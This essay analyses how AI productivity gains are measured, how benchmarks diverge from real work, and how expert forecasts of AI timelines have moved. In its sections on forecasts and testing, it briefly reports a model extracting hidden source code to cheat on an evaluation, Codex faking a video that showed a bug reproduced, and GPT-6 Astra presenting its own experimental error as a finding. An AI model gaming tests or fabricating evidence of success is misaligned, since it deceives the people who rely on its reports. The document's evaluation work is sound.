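As AI gets better at one kind of work, the measures diverge further, so a question about "productivity" becomes harder to interpret unless it specifies which one it means. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the mathematics and defines a "Cadillac task" as one that AI speeds up enormously while adding little value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives examples from colleagues, such as redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

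The philosopher Toby Ord criticised this argument's assumptions about what people value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, Cunningham and Whitfill accepted that these were simplified but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. The assumption that people know how much AI speeds up each task may cause more trouble in practice. The ordering of the three measures depends on it, but METR acknowledges that people divide their time according to the uplift they perceive. If people moved their time to work that only felt faster, as the programmers in the early trial might have done, the order could even reverse.

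The survey answers also give some reasons for doubt. Two of the three questions about value should have produced equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. For example, someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that AI accounts for half of that work's value. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. For a third, agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value.

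METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they corrected for the overconfidence it had found in 2025. They may instead have corrected too much, or AI may help less with the kind of work they do.

The sample is also unlikely to represent technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

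### Comparing one model with the next

If people refuse to work without AI, researchers can give everyone AI and vary the model instead. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, argues for comparing how long tasks take people with the current generation of models and with the next.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of this design from November. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

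METR chose the task, so participants couldn't withhold tasks on which they expected the most help. Both groups also had a capable agent, which gave them less reason to drop out. But the result comes from a single task with an easily measured outcome. The LessWrong post also notes that people may do different tasks once they have the newer model. A speed-up on a fixed task doesn't account for these changes in people's choice of work, which make the gain in speed different from the gain in value.

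The pilot's figure of 1.8 also compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either makes people than working without AI. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on this task, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as without AI. If Opus 4.6 slowed them as much as the early-2025 tools slowed the open-source programmers, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.5 times as fast.

### How much to discount today's self-reports

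METR knows of only one study that asked people to estimate their uplift and also measured the same quantity for the same people by experiment. In that study, the early-2025 trial, people overestimated their uplift by about 40 percentage points. Surveys elsewhere also tend to report larger gains than field experiments. But the experiments mostly date from 2024 or earlier and the surveys from 2025 or later, so better tools may explain part of the difference.

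The programmers in the early trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the people in the 2026 survey made an error of the same proportion, their reported threefold gain in speed would be about twofold, and their reported gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times would be between 0.9 and 1.3 times. The gain in speed would still be large, but it would be unclear whether the work had become more valuable. However, there is no particular reason to expect the proportion to have stayed the same.

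Kwa thinks part of the misperception in 2025 came from inexperience with AI, which would make it less of a problem for people who now use agents every day. The early trial only weakly supports this. Programmers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues saw a speed-up among people with more than 50 hours' experience, but they had too little data to be confident in it.

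Agreement between self-reports is also weak evidence that they are accurate, because many people can share the same mistaken impression. The survey respondents recalled that AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The programmers in the early trial had forecast a similar gain in speed for the same period, but AI turned out to slow them down. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so they may still have been right.

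There is better evidence that AI helps now. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic model gives an uplift of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time spent coding. The new code may be more verbose or less worth writing, so Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

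METR's assessment of Anthropic used model performance data as well as interviews and staff surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The acceleration itself is uncertain, since the estimate falls from about 2 times to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

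So the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to today's agents, but people may still exaggerate how much agents help. In November 2025, heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2 times from Claude Opus 4.5. Hjalmar Wijk, whom wunan quotes on LessWrong, suspected that this figure was inflated. By March 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a median of 4 times. That is 1.6 times Kwa's central estimate, close to the factor of 1.5 from the early trial. But Kwa's estimate covers only coding. If AI also made the rest of the researchers' work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift calculated from the full eightfold increase in code would rise from 2.8 to 3.2, and the staff would have overstated it by only a quarter.

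## When is personal experience better evidence than a benchmark?

People often misjudge how much time an agent saves them, but they know their own work, whereas a benchmark consists of other people's tasks. In May 2025, the leading models could do hour-long benchmark tasks about half the time. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) asked why they hadn't automated more of the short tasks people do every day. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people were still writing them. Looking at their own inbox gave people a better idea of how far automation had got than taking the benchmark literally.

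### What benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can mark, because having experts read thousands of answers for every new model would cost too much. This rules out a lot of ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the differences METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks involve no colleagues or competitors, a single mistake has serious consequences in few of them, and the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them. METR also scored its tasks for "messiness", and in its original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

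Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals often change during a project and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is any good. Longer benchmark tasks would capture more of this, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more.

Benchmarks also leave out the knowledge people build up over months on a project. METR compared its own engineers with the people it pays to attempt tasks, using problems from METR's code. According to Witkin, the engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast. A job that takes a newcomer five hours might take an insider between 17 minutes and an hour, so an agent that saves the newcomer a morning might save the insider nothing. The insider also has to maintain the code, and will find out whether a shortcut causes trouble six months later.

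Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's graph "cannot be saved". Witkin thinks the errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans probably grow with task length, which would mean that true progress is slower than the graph shows. Neither this nor ErnestScribbler's suspicion of the opposite has been tested. One reader of Witkin's article responded that the graph clearly contains some information and that critics should predict where its trend will fail to hold.

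### Code that passes its tests

METR (2025) examined what automatic tests miss. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects in the early-2025 productivity trial, and passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the agent's submissions in full and found that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed the programmers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

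Even an agent that never produced an acceptable result could have saved time. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix a submission, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original programmers had taken about 78 minutes per task, so using the agent would have been faster if instructing it and reading its code took less than 36 minutes. METR calls its estimates very rough, and in the trial itself AI slowed people down. But a programmer who repairs such code every day has a fair idea of what the repairs involve, which a pass rate doesn't show.

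In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by five models for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench coding benchmark. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes.

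After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. The maintainers rejected some changes for style, but others because the code broke something else or didn't fix the original problem.

Maintainers approved only 68% of the work that their own projects had once accepted, so a single rejection is weak evidence that an agent's code is bad. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas people usually revise their work after comments. Tests can be too harsh as well as too lenient. OpenAI notes that programmers write tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other valid ones. METR looked for this error and found it in only one of 27 problems.

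The study gives much weaker evidence about the speed of progress. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So the test scores clearly overstated how good the agents were, but they may have been roughly accurate about how fast the agents were improving.

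Maintainers who counted only the changes they accepted could also have missed some of the improvement between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. The share they accepted hardly rose, but many more of the rejected changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality.

### Epoch AI tries to replace its own staff

Epoch AI's test of models on its own work combines the strengths of personal experience and a benchmark, because people who know the work set the standard and every model gets the same tasks. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

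In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every submission if an employee had handed it in, so the score doesn't mean that the models completed 65% of the tasks or that the job is 65% automated.

Only someone who understood the work would catch some of the failures. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 put too much information into a graphic that was supposed to be in Epoch's style, even though it had plenty of examples.

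In the November round that Hong reported, neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met Epoch's standard for an employee, although they had the top two scores on Epoch's own capabilities index. For a manager at Epoch deciding whether to hand a job to one of these models, this result is better evidence than the index.

The test is less useful to anyone else. Eleven tasks from one research group are a small sample, and with one attempt at each, luck could easily change how the models rank. The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks AI has learned to do, models can keep failing it while they take over more of the job.

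### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that data from real work should now replace extrapolated benchmarks. In his main comparison, the extrapolated 80% time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's figure, which he takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

He also gives a higher extrapolation of 26.7 hours for the leading models on 1 September. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so those horizons are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

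Naam's OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post about how the company's researchers use agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished tasks without human intervention, for two ranges of task length. The last two rows of the table are a rough calculation from those estimates. The calculation places each range at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws the type of success curve METR uses through the two points.

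| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12 minutes for OpenAI, so his figure looks about right. His claim that this horizon is growing slowly also fits, since the implied 80% horizon rose by only about a quarter in seven months. But the implied 50% horizon more than doubled, doubling about every five months. From the same data, one person could report that progress had nearly stalled and another that it was still exponential.

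The 80% figures are also fragile, because they depend on extending the curve far below the two-hour tasks in the data. In an addendum, Naam answers the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If 15% of them were impossible as the researchers set them, leaving those out would put the 80% horizon at about 17 minutes in March and double that, 34 minutes, in October. A small share of impossible requests could hide most of the growth in the 80% horizon.

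Another objection is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons, and the 26.7-hour estimate does look high. METR's March analysis put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, at between about 70 minutes and a little over two hours. At METR's latest doubling time, that range would have grown to between four and eight hours by September. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore more believable than 133 and 177.

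The other possibility is that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, which Naam calls irresponsible. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "led" means doing most of a task under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the figure can't show whether Anthropic is far ahead.

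Part of the remaining gap probably arises because METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to researchers who know the work. If those researchers are 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, as METR's engineers were, the ratio of 33 falls to between about 2 and 7. METR's engineers worked on only a few problems, so the correction is rough, but it suggests that much, though not all, of Naam's gap is a difference in units.

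OpenAI's own descriptions also differ less than they seem to. In September, a post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That system works under human direction, whereas the table includes only tasks completed without help. Fortune (2026) reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks on which agents spent four to eight hours.

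OpenAI's figures have other weaknesses. The company warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The success rate would rise even with no improvement in the agents if researchers got better at choosing suitable tasks, and it would understate any improvement if they became more ambitious. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

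### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The same result on the Remote Labor Index can support opposite impressions. The benchmark gives agents freelance projects that professionals were paid to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in the paper that introduced the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

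| | October 2025 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that succeed | 2.5% | 41.3% | 16.5 times as many |
| Projects that fail | 97.5% | 58.7% | 40% fewer |

The agent's latest score shows that it fails most of the time, but the sixteenfold increase between the two scores shows that it is also improving very fast. A client who hired it for one project in each of the two months would most likely have seen it fail both times, and would have had no reason to suspect such a large improvement.

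The rate of improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Successes rose sixteenfold while failures fell by less than half, and neither figure is the single correct rate of progress.

The difference in scores between models could matter a lot in practice. If briefing the agent and checking its work took a third as long as doing a project by hand, the agent would save time overall only if it succeeded on more than a third of projects. Anthropic gives scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so using either on every project would have lost time, but using Fable 5.2 would save it. However, a freelancer usually gets a brief and hands over a result, so the index gives little evidence about work that depends on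 months inside an organisation.

### What a person's own tasks can settle

Personal experience is most informative when someone gives an agent work they need done and checks the whole result. Suppose a benchmark suggests that an agent should succeed on 80% of a programmer's tasks, but the agent succeeds on only three of the first twelve. If 80% were right and the tasks were unrelated, a result that bad would happen about once in 16,000 tries, so the programmer should trust their own record over the benchmark.

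If all twelve tasks came from one project, they would be a good guide to whether the agent is worth using on that project, because they are samples of the same work. They would be weak evidence about how the agent does elsewhere or about AI in general, but that hardly matters to a programmer who is only deciding whether to keep using it there.

A demonstration is a much weaker kind of experience. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), an experienced user, calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. One of his examples is a video the model made when he asked for the most impressive thing he could share. The model could choose what to make, whereas Epoch's staff needed specific work done to a specific standard. Mollick's verdict is compatible with Epoch's because he also says that important gaps remain and that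 his definition excludes most actual jobs.

Regular users can also recognise value that a success rate misses. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and weak research judgement, and their agents failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Yet in a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, and people overestimate how much AI helps them. Still, an agent that needs occasional correction can be very useful, even though OpenAI's unaided success rate counts any task that needed correction as a failure.

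Benchmarks are better evidence than personal experience of how fast agents are improving, even when they misstate how capable the agents are, because an improvement may not show in everyday work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that the difference appears on long or difficult work. Someone who used both models for everyday jobs could truthfully report no progress, although the newer one completed about twice as many of the freelance projects.

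## Do the forecasts of AI experts swing too?

The forecasts of AI experts swing too, even though experts can compare benchmarks with their own experience of agents. During 2025, several well-known forecasters came to expect powerful AI later than before, and by November 2026 the same people expected it much sooner. They published dates and probabilities, often with their reasons, so anyone can check how much of this movement the evidence justified.

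### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model's 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat under 20 hours, and that she went higher because recent growth might be faster.

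A month later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take the number literally, but agents had also completed some very precisely specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. She now guessed that the horizon on METR's kind of task would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

So far, the result lies between her two forecasts. In November, Faisal reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could do tasks about a working week long, or roughly 40 hours. That is 1.7 times her January median, at the top edge of her range, and less than half of her February guess. METR may find longer horizons for newer models. But GPT-6 Astra was already out in September, and one more doubling by the end of December would give about 80 hours, still below her February guess.

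The January forecast, which Cotra said felt "much too conservative", may therefore end up about as close as its replacement. Extrapolating from an updated trend would have worked well too. Two weeks after her January forecast, METR put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, that gives about 34 hours in late November 2026 and 42 hours by the end of that year. Cotra gave too much weight to the slower growth before 2023 in her January forecast, and may have overcorrected in February. METR has changed its tasks since then, so none of these comparisons is exact.

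Even whether such a forecast proves correct can depend on a scoring decision. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

### Greenblatt's return to 26%

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. He forecasts when AI will be able to fully automate AI research and development. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that this will happen by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

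He lowered his probability even though progress had sped up. By his figures, METR's horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. But in January he had thought that much larger training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August, and GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Lowering his probability made sense because he had given some weight to a leap that didn't happen.

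He also predicted that the horizon would double about every 170 days. At that rate, it would reach one working week in July 2027 and two around the start of 2028. METR reported a horizon of one working week about eight months before July 2027.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE is software engineering), Greenblatt roughly doubled his 15%, to just under 30%. However, the higher figure is for a slightly easier milestone, the point at which a company would do better to fire all its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation he gave perhaps 26%, almost the same as his 25% at the start of 2025, though with about a year less to go, it implied faster progress.

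Several models in a row had beaten Greenblatt's expectations, and he had run agents on two software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth. On such projects an agent can write its own tests, see what fails and try again, so it can usually recover from its mistakes. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on this kind of work to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and he now thought they were about 20 times as long.

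This was partly personal experience, but he could compare it with a prediction and see how large his error was. The same agents showed poor judgement on his research projects, which kept him from generalising too far. He also called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". In the week before he published, he had moved towards longer timelines just by thinking more. Some of the movement in an expert's forecast is therefore noise in their judgement.

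### The AI Futures Project moves later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the past forecasts of two of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The table gives their median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row uses the later shift of about a year and a half.

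| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than Lifland had expected, such as GPT-4 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Arguments and results from their first timelines model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
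| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Little change |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | METR's faster trend and new models |

Some news reports exaggerated the move to later dates by comparing 2027, which had been the most likely year, with a new median. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot within one forecast. Suppose someone gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

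AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding.

Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved the other way, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had switched to METR's revised tasks, added new models and shortened its estimate of the doubling time, mostly because of data. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AI would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that judgement alone would bring the date forward by about six months, a third of the total change.

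By August, the group had three ways to predict when coding would be automated, based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Less than three months later, METR assessed that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The group calculated from this that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the group's most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

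In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their probabilities that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. A year earlier, Lifland's median for a similar milestone was 2035.

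If METR's figure is accurate, some revision was clearly right, because the group's model had given that figure such a low probability. But a similar calculation using METR's lower estimate of the acceleration, 1.4 times, would put AI's contribution at only about 1.3 times. The group published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change its main conclusions. Its simpler methods, which extend recent trends, mostly gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on the 1.7 figure.

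### Patel changes his mind, and Erdil mostly doesn't

Patel's forecasts started from personal experience. In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his show. He rated the models five out of ten, and the experience had lengthened his timelines.

His main complaint was that models didn't learn on the job. A human editor gradually picks up what the audience likes, but a model loses what it has learned when a session ends. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar job.

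In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His evidence included METR's report on Anthropic and the speed of progress in mathematics. He also noted that the heaviest agent users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000 over one summer, though spending doesn't show how much the agents achieved.

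Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI is already good at. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas AI companies mainly want to know whether a method trains better models. But a computer can check a proof cheaply, while testing a training method may require a very expensive experiment. Greenblatt thinks most AI research needs either expensive tests or good judgement, and models are still weaker at judgement.

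In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered a reader who used AI all day at work and was "not seeing" anything like it. He replied that he also used AI daily, and had himself argued for a year and a half that models' inability to learn made them less productive. So he stood by his complaints from 2025 but had changed his view of how soon automated research might fix the problems. The dates he gave also moved less than the tone of the two essays suggests. In 2025 he already thought that AI that learned on the job might quickly become superintelligent, and his date for that was 2032.

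Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, still expects full automation to take longer. In late November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gave his median forecast as 2040. Erdil put the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree about whether better AI can keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil doubts that the evidence justifies much confidence that it can.

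An earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, when changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well as more powerful machines. The title is a headline about two people, not a forecast by either of them, so it doesn't show that Erdil's date has moved much closer. His predictions for 2027 will be easier to check. He expects AI to be able to beat any game sold on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

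### How groups of forecasters have done

A few people's forecasts could be unusual, so larger groups are worth checking too. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, compared their forecasts with what happened. These are the average probabilities each group gave to the actual results on four AI questions.

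| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse. Faster progress in language models would raise all four scores together, so these failures aren't independent. But neither group was clearly more accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions, which included other subjects.

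Forecasters had made a similar mistake over a single year. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected 12.7% on MATH, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. On a test of whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberately misleading changes to pictures, their forecast of 70.4% was slightly too high, as the result was 66.6%. Lifland's move in July 2022 followed from the MATH and MMLU results. He wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on both benchmarks.

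The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of more than 300 experts that it surveys regularly. In 2025 the panel gave a 60% chance that by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematics problems. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. This early success suggests that the panel underestimated how fast AI would progress in mathematics, though a single result can't refute a 60% forecast.

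Forecasts have also been too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In August, AI Futures Project put it at 70% to 90%. The project's largest error was about public opinion, since the survey it had chosen showed no rise in how important people considered AI.

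The 2025 forecasts of more than 400 people surveyed by AI Digest had a similar mix of errors. Typical forecasts for benchmarks were fairly close, but respondents greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern. In January, Lifland invited predictions for 2026 about benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Forecasters will soon be able to score them.

### Revision or overreaction?

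Forecasts should change with new data, so a large change isn't by itself evidence of overreaction. Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 to the end of 2030 and most of the way back in under two years, but each move could have been reasonable at the time. A formal test for overreaction needs a series of probabilities for one fixed question, and these forecasters sometimes changed the milestones they were forecasting.

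The reasons forecasters recorded still help show whether a revision was justified. Their forecasts moved to later dates in 2025 even though measured progress hadn't slowed. Wiblin (2026) points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend, though the public saw it as a flop. Greenblatt could justify his revision because a specific leap he had thought possible didn't happen. Someone who only felt let down by GPT-5 had no such reason to expect slower progress.

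Early in 2026, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, published an explanation of why experts' timelines had lengthened, just as opinion was reversing. He now also warns against reading too much into short periods of rapid growth. For example, Anthropic's revenue had recently grown so fast that, if the pace continued, it would equal the world's current GDP in early 2028.

Many forecasters also changed their forecasts in the same direction in November 2026, which makes the shift look better supported than it is. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's report about Anthropic, so counting both as support partly counts the same evidence twice. Forecasters also influence one another directly. For example, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when estimating in August how fast uplift was growing.

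In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but worries that some went too far. He puts the chance of an AI that could take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He suspects that many people were making changes they should have made months earlier, since AI companies had already been reporting fast internal progress. If he is right, part of what looks like a sudden overreaction was a delayed response to those earlier reports.

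Without written forecasts, nobody could tell these explanations apart. Cotra's median was too low, but her range shows that she had considered 40 hours possible. The AI Futures Project could see that its model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to what METR found, and started looking for the faulty assumption. A user who only remembers being amazed in December has no comparable error to investigate.

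Even people who forecast for a living can forget why they changed their forecasts. Lifland's record shows that he moved his median from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, and then to 2035 by mid-2024. When he later tried to explain both changes, he wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he made them.

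## What would systematic forecasting add to personal impressions?

Suppose a developer has just had a bad week with a coding agent and wonders whether agents will handle most of the team's four-hour tasks within a year. A skilled forecaster would define the question precisely, check how agents have progressed so far, give a probability, and then adjust it in proportion to new evidence. The arithmetic is simple, and the bad week would change the forecast much less than seems right at the time.

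### A question that someone could settle

Two colleagues could watch the same agent in a year's time and disagree about whether it "handles most four-hour tasks". They might have different agents in mind, allow different amounts of help, or apply different standards. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* gives an example of different standards. Programmers who cared about testing rated the tests that language models write by default between worthless and marginally useful. Others raved about them, but Luu found that they had done almost no testing before.

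The agent's own report isn't reliable evidence of success either. In mid-2025, Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a convincing video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the video showed an artificial setup that faked the bug, so a log based on Codex's report would have wrongly recorded a success.

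A usable version of the question might be whether the best agent the team can afford on 1 December 2027 will complete at least 15 of 20 chosen tasks, each of which took a team member three to five hours. The agent gets one attempt at each task, without help. It passes a task if the team's usual reviewer would merge the code after at most ten minutes of corrections.

The threshold of 15 is a choice. "Most" could mean 11 out of 20, but a team that wanted to hand over such work by default would probably want a higher number.

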